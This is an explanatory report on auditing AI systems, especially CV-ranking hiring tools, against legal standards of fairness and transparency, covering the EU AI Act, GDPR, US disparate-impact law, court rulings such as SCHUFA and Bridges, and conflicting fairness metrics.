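# Auditing AI systems against legal standards of fairness and transparency

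## What is an audit of an AI system against a legal standard?

An audit of an AI system is a structured, independent examination of the system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, that ends in a stated opinion. The auditor compares evidence with requirements set beforehand. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes three older practices from which AI auditors have borrowed their methods: audits of company accounts, industrial safety audits, and the field experiments that social scientists run to detect discrimination. A requirement that comes from a statute often depends on an evaluative word such as "fair", "reasonable" or "sufficient". Lawyers call such a requirement a legal standard, and applying it takes judgement in each case.

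For example, a recruiter gives CV-ranking software a job description and 400 applications, and the software returns a score for every applicant and a list of the top five. The European Commission's guidance page *Employment* classes such tools as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The tool's provider, the company that develops it, will therefore have to comply with *Article 13* of the Act, which in the European Commission's consolidated text requires the tool's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the tool, here the recruiters' employers.

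To decide whether the tool passes, an auditor can read the manual and watch recruiters at work. The auditor might find that recruiters understand that 82 is a better score than 74, but don't know whether an eight-point gap is meaningful or whether the tool is less reliable for people with career breaks. Article 13 does not specify how much of this recruiters must understand.

### The laws that recur

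The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018 and covers most organisations that handle personal data. They must process the data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and the regulation limits their use of fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A CV-ranking tool that is on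 the market before December 2027 will generally be exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services in the EU and places the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and must pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance at least once a year.

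New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group.

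### Legal rules and legal standards

Local Law 144's one-year limit is a legal rule. It fixes in advance what employers must do, and an auditor can check compliance by comparing dates. Article 13 of the AI Act combines rules and standards. Its first paragraph, which requires sufficient transparency, is a legal standard. Its third paragraph is more like a checklist of what the instructions for use must contain, including the provider's contact details, the tool's accuracy and the computing hardware it needs. An auditor can easily check whether contact details are present, but other items require judgement, because the provider must report how the tool performs for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

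Careful drafting cannot remove this problem entirely. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the point in 1958 with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park (reproduced on the Harvard teaching page *Legal Theory*). The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car is debatable. Hart argued that general words have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of law its open texture, an idea that Bix (1991) traces to Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Law has to address classes of people and acts because legislators cannot instruct each citizen separately. They also cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they will not have decided what they want in cases they never imagined.

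Article 13 also has a core, since a tool that outputs only a ranking and comes with no instructions fails on any reading. But "sufficiently" has a far wider penumbra than "vehicle", and most real products will fall inside it.

Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller thought that even the core of settled meaning was an illusion. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule forbids the memorial until one asks what the rule is for. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's conclusion that a rule's wording could never settle a case by itself. That is probably too strong for an auditor's purposes, since a manual without the provider's address breaches Article 13 under any theory of language. But the open-ended part of the article is hard to apply without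 considering its purpose, as Fuller advised. Recital 72 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supplies some of that purpose by saying that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, evaluate it, and know its strengths and limits. An auditor who confirms that a manual exists, but never finds out whether recruiters can use it, has not checked whether it serves that purpose.

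In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats a legislature's choice between a rule and a standard as a question of cost and timing. A legislature gives a rule its content before people act, whereas a legal standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or regulator applies it to what somebody has done. Rules therefore cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret, for people deciding how to behave and for whoever judges them later. In a simplified form of the argument, suppose a detailed rule costs an extra *R* to draft and saves *s* each time someone has to work out what the law requires. Over *n* such occasions, the rule is cheaper if *n* × *s* is greater than *R*. Rules suit conduct that is common and much the same everywhere, such as driving on a motorway, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

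Article 13 applies to high-risk AI systems as varied as CV rankers, exam-scoring software and AI in surgical robots, whose users need to know different things. A rule that every tool must display its five most heavily weighted factors would burden products whose users don't need the list, and a product could comply by displaying five factors nobody can interpret. The technology also changes quickly. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. They required "reasonable and adequate" safeguards instead of listing the filters that a general-purpose image generator must have, and explained in a recital that adequate safeguards keep up with the state of the art.

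EU legislators expected technical standards, the documents in which standards bodies describe how to build, test or manage something, to supply much of the detail missing from the law. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The Digital Omnibus gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. By October 2026 the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. An auditor of the CV-ranking tool therefore has very little official detail to work from.

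### The parts of an audit

The auditor first has to establish which legal provision applies, from what date, and who owes the duty to whom. In the example, the provider owes the recruiters' employers a transparent tool. An auditor who faulted an employer under Article 13 for a bad manual would have the wrong auditee (the organisation under audit).

A statutory duty is usually worded too generally to test, so the auditor needs a criterion, which is a specific statement to compare with the evidence. For a tool that scores job applicants, one criterion might be that a recruiter who has read the instructions can explain what a score measures and name the kinds of applicant for whom it is less reliable. Choosing a criterion involves interpreting the law. Another auditor might require only that recruiters know the score is advisory, so the same tool could pass one audit and fail the other.

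The auditor then gathers evidence about the product and the provider's organisation. To test the product, the auditor can run chosen CVs through the tool and examine the scores, or show recruiters a set of rankings and ask how they interpret them. Evidence about the organisation can include its records of testing or its procedure for updating the manual. Mökander calls these approaches technology-oriented and process-oriented, and argues that a good audit needs both. Both matter here because a well-run company can still ship a confusing interface, and a clear one can get worse after an update if nobody is responsible for it.

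The auditor must judge whether the evidence meets the criterion and, on that basis, whether the duty has been met. For example, if 17 of 20 recruiters explain the tool's scores correctly, the auditor still has to decide whether 85 per cent is enough, whether the three mistakes were serious, and whether 20 people at one firm resemble the tool's other users.

An audit results in an opinion, which in DSA audits can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor could not obtain enough evidence to reach a verdict, they should say so in a disclaimer of opinion.

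### Reasonable and limited assurance

Opinions also differ in how much confidence they provide. The accounting profession distinguishes two levels in ISAE 3000, its international technical standard for audits of matters other than historical financial accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make a positive statement, for example that the tool met the criterion in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, often little more than interviews and document review, and the auditor gives the conclusion in a negative form, saying that nothing came to light to suggest that the tool fell short. The EU's rules for DSA audits require reasonable assurance.

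An auditor can test more recruiters to estimate more precisely how many understand an AI system's scores. If 17 of 20 recruiters answer correctly, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all recruiters who understand the scores runs from roughly 64 to 95 per cent. If 170 of 200 answer correctly, the interval narrows to about 79 to 89 per cent. However, no amount of testing would show whether the legal standard requires 80 per cent or 95.

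### Internal, commissioned and adversarial audits

Three kinds of auditor may examine the same tool. Internal auditors work for the provider or the deployer. They have access to source code, training data and staff, and they can get a problem fixed before the product ships. But outsiders have reasons to discount their findings. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits and that the public does not regard these audits as independent.

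In a commissioned audit, the auditee hires an outside firm. The firm's name lends credibility and its contract gives it access to documents, but the auditee pays and often influences the scope. Mökander takes up the view of Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, that the main function of such audits is to "produce comfort". That comfort has a legitimate use, because investors and customers need some basis for trust, but a reader should check what the firm was hired to examine.

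Adversarial auditors work without the auditee's consent. They are usually researchers, journalists or campaigners, and their methods come from the social sciences. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were alike except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Researchers can test a ranking tool in much the same way by submitting paired résumés. This method is good at detecting discrimination, but it is much less useful for checking compliance with Article 13, because an outsider who submits applications cannot see the recruiter's screen or the instructions that came with the product.

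### Impact assessments, certification and court rulings

An organisation carries out its own impact assessment, generally before launching a system, to work out whom the system might harm and what to do about it. The GDPR requires one where data processing is likely to put people at high risk. An auditor needs some independence from the people being audited, and can use the impact assessment as part of the evidence. Under the DSA, the platform assesses its own risks, and an auditor then examines whether it did so properly.

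In certification, the certifier works from a fixed scheme and issues a certificate that carries legal or commercial weight. Under the AI Act the certifiers are notified bodies, independent organisations that EU member states designate. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, they examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and then keep the management system under surveillance. Providers of recruitment systems instead follow a procedure of "internal control", with no notified body involved, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, although Verma and colleagues write as though notified bodies will assess hiring tools. Under Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own documentation. The Commission has the power to require outside assessment of these tools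 later. Until it does, an independent audit of the CV-ranking tool under Article 13 will happen only if somebody chooses to commission one or a regulator steps in.

An auditor's opinion does not bind a regulator or a court. For AI systems built into very large platforms, the Digital Omnibus tells regulators to begin with the platform's DSA risk assessment and audit, but explicitly allows the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces parts of the AI Act, to investigate and find a breach afterwards. For most other hiring tools, national authorities have that power. Regulators can also demand information from the company under the GDPR and the AI Act, as the training chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes, whereas a commissioned auditor depends on what the contract allows. The Court of Justice of the EU can in turn cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the AI Office imposes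 under the Act, and only the courts can settle what "sufficiently transparent" means in law. A company may offer a positive audit opinion as evidence that it took care, and a claimant may rely on a negative one, but the judge can disagree with either.

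## What do laws mean by "fair" and "transparent"?

No court has yet had to interpret "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13 of the AI Act, because the duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But courts and equality bodies have interpreted similar words in older laws, and auditors can learn a good deal from their interpretations. "Fair" and "transparent" each have several legal meanings, so a CV-ranking tool might be fair under one law and unlawful under another.

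### Fair use of personal data

The GDPR requires fairness in Article 5(1)(a) but does not define the word. The European Data Protection Board, through which national authorities agree on common guidance, interpreted it in guidelines adopted in 2020. Under these guidelines, organisations should use data in ways that people would reasonably expect, should not mislead people or harm them without justification, and should compensate for imbalances of power. Job applicants are in a weak position, since few can refuse to let an employer's software rank them. They also would not expect a vendor to reuse their CVs to predict who is likely to join a trade union.

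Fairness in this sense is broader than equal treatment. A tool that scored all applicants on their private social media posts could be unfair even if it treated men and women identically. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) cited a GDPR recital that links fair processing to appropriate statistical procedures, a low risk of error and the prevention of discriminatory effects. The court added that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance, so missing records are a problem even if nobody can identify an applicant who was harmed.

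### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU equality law has narrower and more developed tests. Under Directive 2006/54, which covers sex equality at work, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their sex than another person in a comparable situation. A tool that deducted points because a candidate was a woman would do this. An employer could defend it only under narrow exceptions, such as a job for which sex is a genuine requirement. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. In *Recruiter of computer?*, the Dutch equality body warns employers that algorithms can discriminate in both ways, and that the employer is responsible even when the discrimination is accidental.

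Suppose the CV-ranking tool deducts ten points for any career break longer than a year. Half of the 400 applicants are women, and 60 women and 16 men have had such a break. A court would work through five questions.

1. Does the practice put one group at a disadvantage? The deduction affects 30 per cent of the women and 8 per cent of the men. The directive sets no percentage at which a difference becomes a "particular disadvantage".
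2. Who belongs in the comparison? The court could compare all 400 applicants, or only those with the qualifications the job requires. The gap might be larger or smaller among qualified applicants, so this choice can decide the case.
3. Does the employer have a legitimate aim? It must identify a real aim that has nothing to do with sex, such as hiring people whose skills are up to date.
4. Is the practice suitable for achieving that aim? If the employer's own records show that people who have taken a break perform just as well as their colleagues, the deduction fails here.
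5. Is the practice necessary? A short skills test would measure current skills directly and would probably harm fewer women. The employer would have to explain why it could not use one.

The claimant does not have to prove all of this. Once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, which includes justifying the practice. Selection rates are evidence on only the first two questions. To answer the others, the auditor needs to know what the score predicts and which alternatives the employer considered.

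Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate" measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative". A provider could do all this conscientiously and still sell a tool that discriminates indirectly at a particular firm, because the tool's effect depends on the job and on who applies. Providers also have some freedom in deciding what to measure. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that a draft technical standard would let them choose their own measure of bias as long as they justify it.

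### Disparate impact in the United States

US lawyers draw a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both in employment. In a disparate-impact case, the worker first shows that a practice has this effect, and the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective, less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In the EU, the employer must instead show that no less harmful alternative would work.

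Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact part of this law. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges (Dorsey, 2025). In 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unlawful (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026).

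Agencies have also rewritten their regulations under Title VI of the same act, which bars race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations in December 2025, and Ogletree Deakins lists Interior, Transportation and Agriculture among the departments that had done the same by June 2026. Private claimants cannot bring disparate impact claims under Title VI instead, because the Supreme Court ruled them out in *Sandoval*, according to the National Law Review.

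None of this changed the text of Title VII, so workers can still sue their employers over a hiring tool's disparate impact. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* notes that the Justice Department also still intends to infer deliberate discrimination from differences in outcomes between racial groups. An auditor's impact ratio could therefore become evidence of intentional discrimination, which is a more serious accusation than disparate impact.

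Colorado has also narrowed its law. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, and that only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The remaining requirements are mostly about transparency. A deployer must explain an adverse decision and offer human review on request, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement of Its Landmark AI Act*.

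The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the AI company xAI is challenging it in court. LawFuel reports that enforcement is stayed until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will not file until the state finishes its detailed regulations. Auditors in Colorado may soon have to check compliance with a duty to give explanations, but the state's AI law no longer provides a general duty to prevent discrimination that they can audit against.

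### Transparent to whom?

Transparency duties differ mainly in who has to understand the system.

| Who must understand | Main provisions | What they should be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | GDPR, Articles 12 to 15 and 22 | Which of their data an automated decision used and how, clearly enough to contest it |
| The deployer | AI Act, Article 13 | What the output means and how to use it appropriately |
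| The platform user | Digital Services Act, Article 27 | What mainly determines the content they see, and how to change it |
| The authority | GDPR, Article 58 | Everything it needs for an investigation, including personal data |

Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell people about automated decisions when it obtains their data (Articles 13 and 14) and again if they ask (Article 15). Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Article 22 limits fully automated decisions. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

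Information that suits one of these readers can be useless to another. An authority might find the answers it needs in the source code of the CV-ranking tool, but a rejected applicant would learn nothing from it. A one-line explanation might satisfy the applicant but leave the recruiter unsure how far to trust the scores.

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see. If a platform offers several versions, users must be able to switch between them through a "directly and easily accessible" function. The largest platforms must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict a user's interests. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta had such an option on Facebook and Instagram, but did not display it prominently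 and reset it whenever users closed the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choices and make the option easier to find.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld that order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. It also considered Instagram's iPhone app, where users open the menu of feeds by tapping a "v" next to the words "For You". Bits of Freedom argued that many users would not realise this. The judges found it plausible that people recognise the symbol as a downward arrow for a drop-down menu, relying on Meta's explanation, which Bits of Freedom had not contradicted. An auditor who had to give reasonable assurance on the same point would do better to ask a sample of users to switch feeds and count how many managed it. The ruling is provisional, and Meta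 intends to dispute the underlying breach in full proceedings.

### Explaining a credit score

The Court of Justice has done the most to define what the person affected is entitled to know. Its 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a company that sells credit scores to German lenders. A woman the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed negative information about her to a lender, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

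If SCHUFA was right, OQ had no way to get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA did not owe her one and the lender did not know how the score worked. The Court of Justice wanted to close this gap. Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's process was automated. On the effects, they relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the GDPR's exceptions to score people, and the Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether national law provided one.

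An auditor can collect the same kind of evidence about a CV-ranking tool by checking how often recruiters interview applicants with low scores. If they almost never do, the fact that they are allowed to doesn't help the employer much. But the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score, so whether a tool that recruiters follow 70 per cent of the time meets the test is a matter of judgement. The comparison is also imperfect, because SCHUFA ran its own scoring business, whereas many software vendors handle applicants' data on the employer's behalf.

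In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked an expert what information she needed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value Dun & Bradstreet had assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores so that she could check the calculation.

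The Court of Justice instead reasoned from the purpose of the explanation. People have a right to contest an automated decision, and they can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The judges therefore held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, a company might tell a job applicant that one more year of experience would have put her on the shortlist.

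An auditor can test that statement by adding a year to the CV and running the tool again. The test is worth running because an explanation can be easy to read but untrue, as the one CK received apparently was. The court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judgment does not give commissioned auditors the same access.

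### Whose job is it to look for bias?

A person who suspects that a system discriminates usually cannot inspect it, so several rulings have required the organisation that runs the system to investigate. The leading case in England and Wales is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police had used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between 2017 and 2019. The software compared passing faces with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and alerted an officer to possible matches. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, challenged the practice.

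One of Bridges's arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police replied that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. They also had statistics from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Of the alerts for women, 82 per cent were false, compared with 66 per cent for men. The officer attributed the difference mainly to two women on the watchlist with generic features. About 98.5 per cent of the false alerts involved people he classed as "white north European", and he concluded that he had seen no bias.

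The Court of Appeal found that he had used the wrong statistics, because he did not know the race or sex of everyone who had walked past. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 white people and 500 black people pass a camera, and the software produces 20 false alerts for the white group and 3 for the black group. White people account for 87 per cent of the false alerts, yet a black passer-by is three times as likely to trigger one. The police could not reconstruct the missing figures because they deleted the images of people who did not match, to protect their privacy. The judges accepted this, but said that the software might still have a built-in bias that somebody needed to test for.

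A witness for the software's manufacturer said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but declined to give details for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable but insufficient, because the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier. They also observed that people make mistakes when identifying faces, and that the human check did not help the police learn whether the software was biased. The police had breached their duty by never trying to find this out, either themselves or through independent verification.

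The judges noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. But the equality duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision, so the police could breach it even with a fair system. The police also lost on privacy, because no clear guidance limited where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. They won on proportionality, because the court considered the potential benefits great and the effect on Bridges minor.

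In *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see *Bridges* as part of a wider trend and compare it with *Ewert v Canada* (2018). In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against a prison service that had assessed Jeffery Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, with psychological tools developed mainly on non-Indigenous people. It was enough that there were credible, long-standing concerns about the tools and that the government could have done the research but had not. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were inaccurate for him.

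Equality bodies have applied similar reasoning to a private company. The campaign group Global Witness examined which Facebook users saw job advertisements that targeted neither sex. Napolitano recounts that in France, women made up 93 per cent of the audience for a preschool teacher advertisement and 6 per cent for a mechanic advertisement. The mix of men and women on Facebook is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Even if 60 per cent of French users were women, a woman would have been about nine times as likely as a man to see the preschool advertisement.

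The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on the Dutch evidence in February 2025. The claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, describe its reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute treated the display of job advertisements as a service covered by equality law, and accepted that Global Witness's research created a presumption of indirect discrimination. Meta then had to rebut that presumption and failed. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, and that Meta had not shown it did so.

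France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found indirect sex discrimination in October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta disagreed with the decision. It had argued that its algorithm is only meant to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one.

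Under the five-question test, this defence mainly addresses the aim. Showing people relevant advertisements is a legitimate aim, and advertisers would otherwise waste money. But the comparison does little to show that the skew is necessary, because anyone can buy a sports magazine, whereas a woman on Facebook does not know which vacancies the algorithm has not shown her. If the algorithm learns people's interests from their past behaviour, it may also reproduce the job segregation that equality law is supposed to reduce. To justify the gap, Meta would need evidence that less skewed delivery would not reach enough suitable applicants.

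### What an auditor can take from these rulings

The rulings are most useful for showing which evidence is too weak. After *Bridges*, an auditor should not accept a vendor's general assurances about training data, or error figures that leave out the people the system did not flag. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, a provider cannot satisfy the duty to explain by publishing a formula. The Facebook decisions suggest that a platform that has never monitored its own outcomes will struggle to rebut an outsider's test, even a fairly simple one.

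The verdicts themselves are harder to apply elsewhere. The equality duty in *Bridges* binds public authorities in Great Britain, so a private employer in Munich could not breach it. The Dutch Institute's rulings are not legally binding, and the French watchdog issued a recommendation, although a court might find either persuasive. The Court of Justice was interpreting the rights of people affected by a decision. From an explanation that satisfies those rights, an applicant could learn why she missed the shortlist, but a recruiter would not learn whether an eight-point gap between two candidates means anything. Article 13 of the AI Act is more about what the recruiter needs to know.

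The rulings also set no threshold for how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, or for what share of people must understand an explanation. Judges can often avoid such questions because they decide one dispute at a time, and the organisations in these cases had mostly failed by a wide margin or not investigated at all. The rulings are much less useful to an auditor whose client has tested its tool carefully and found a modest gap.

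## Can a fairness metric show that the legal standard is met?

Courts have not set a threshold for judging a modest gap between two groups, and statistics may not supply one either. Computer scientists have proposed many fairness metrics, which are simple formulas for comparing how a system treats different groups, but these often give conflicting results for the same tool.

### One hiring tool, several measures

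Suppose a tool screens 100 job applicants from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are qualified. The tool recommends 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones in each group.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | recommended ÷ all applicants | 52 ÷ 100 = 52% | 31 ÷ 100 = 31% |
| True positive rate | qualified and recommended ÷ all qualified | 48 ÷ 60 = 80% | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
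| False positive rate | unqualified and recommended ÷ all unqualified | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% | 7 ÷ 70 = 10% |
| Precision | qualified and recommended ÷ all recommended | 48 ÷ 52 = 92% | 24 ÷ 31 = 77% |

The impact ratio divides group B's selection rate by group A's, which gives 31 ÷ 52, or about 0.60.

Whether the tool looks fair depends on who is judging it. A qualified applicant cares most about the true positive rate, which is her chance of being recommended and is the same in both groups. A campaigner concerned with who gets the jobs will look at the selection rate, which is much lower for group B. A recruiter may care most about precision, and will notice that nearly a quarter of the people recommended from group B can't do the job.

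### Why the measures conflict

The developer cannot make every measure equal by tuning the tool. To equalise precision, the developer could make the tool stricter with group B, so that it recommends the same 24 qualified applicants but only two unqualified ones. Precision would then be 92 per cent in both groups. But an unqualified applicant would have a 10 per cent chance of a recommendation in group A and a 3 per cent chance in group B, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.50.

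To equalise selection rates instead, the tool would have to recommend 52 people from group B, which has only 30 qualified applicants. Even if it found all 30, the other 22 recommendations would go to unqualified people, and precision in group B would drop to 58 per cent. A perfect tool, which recommended every qualified applicant and nobody else, would have an impact ratio of 0.50, which is worse than the ratio for the imperfect tool in the table.

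The same conflict arises with almost any numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, known as the base rate, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. Among *n* applicants, the tool recommends *n* × *p* × *t* qualified people and *n* × (1 − *p*) × *f* unqualified ones. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a recommended person is qualified:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ *f*

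Let *t* be the share of qualified people the tool recommends, *f* the share of unqualified people it recommends, and *p* the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate). The odds that a recommended person is qualified are *t* ÷ *f* multiplied by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If error rates are equal, *t* ÷ *f* is the same for both groups (8 here), but *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 1.5 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, so the odds are 12 to 1 and about 3.4 to 1. Precision can then be equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool never recommends an unqualified person. With equal error rates, selection rates also differ, by the gap in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*), which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. To remove that difference while the base rates differ, the tool would have to recommend unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

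Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that several common metrics conflict in this way when base rates differ, except under narrow conditions, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) recounts. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores around the same time.

Both proofs followed a public argument over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the false positive rate was higher for black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied a similar risk of reoffending for each racial group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes an analysis that confirmed both claims. The two sides used the same data but different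 definitions of fairness.

The proofs do not rule out a lawful tool, because no law in this report requires every metric to be equal at once. But they do mean that somebody has to choose which metrics to prioritise, and Napolitano notes that the draft European technical standard on bias accepts this. When an employer combines software from several vendors, there may be no single choice. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that if each vendor optimises its component for a different metric, the combined system may satisfy none of them, even though every vendor can claim to comply.

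### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known numerical threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B would need 42 recommendations to reach that threshold, and it has 31. A smaller gap could still count as evidence of adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap might not if it was based on small numbers.

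The agencies had limited resources and used the four-fifths rule as a rough guide to which employers to pursue. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) argues that computer scientists then mistook the rule for the legal test. In court, the parties first argue about which population to compare. They also need a suitable significance test, such as Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if selection had nothing to do with group membership. The worker must also connect the gap to one of the employer's practices, which the employer can still justify. An impact ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for the worker to win, and judges give more weight to significance tests.

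Researchers also changed the guideline when they turned it into a formula. The original compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while a widely used version compares the minority with the majority and so misses any disadvantage to the majority. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If a tool passes 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the guideline's threshold of 0.8, but women are five times as likely as men to be rejected.

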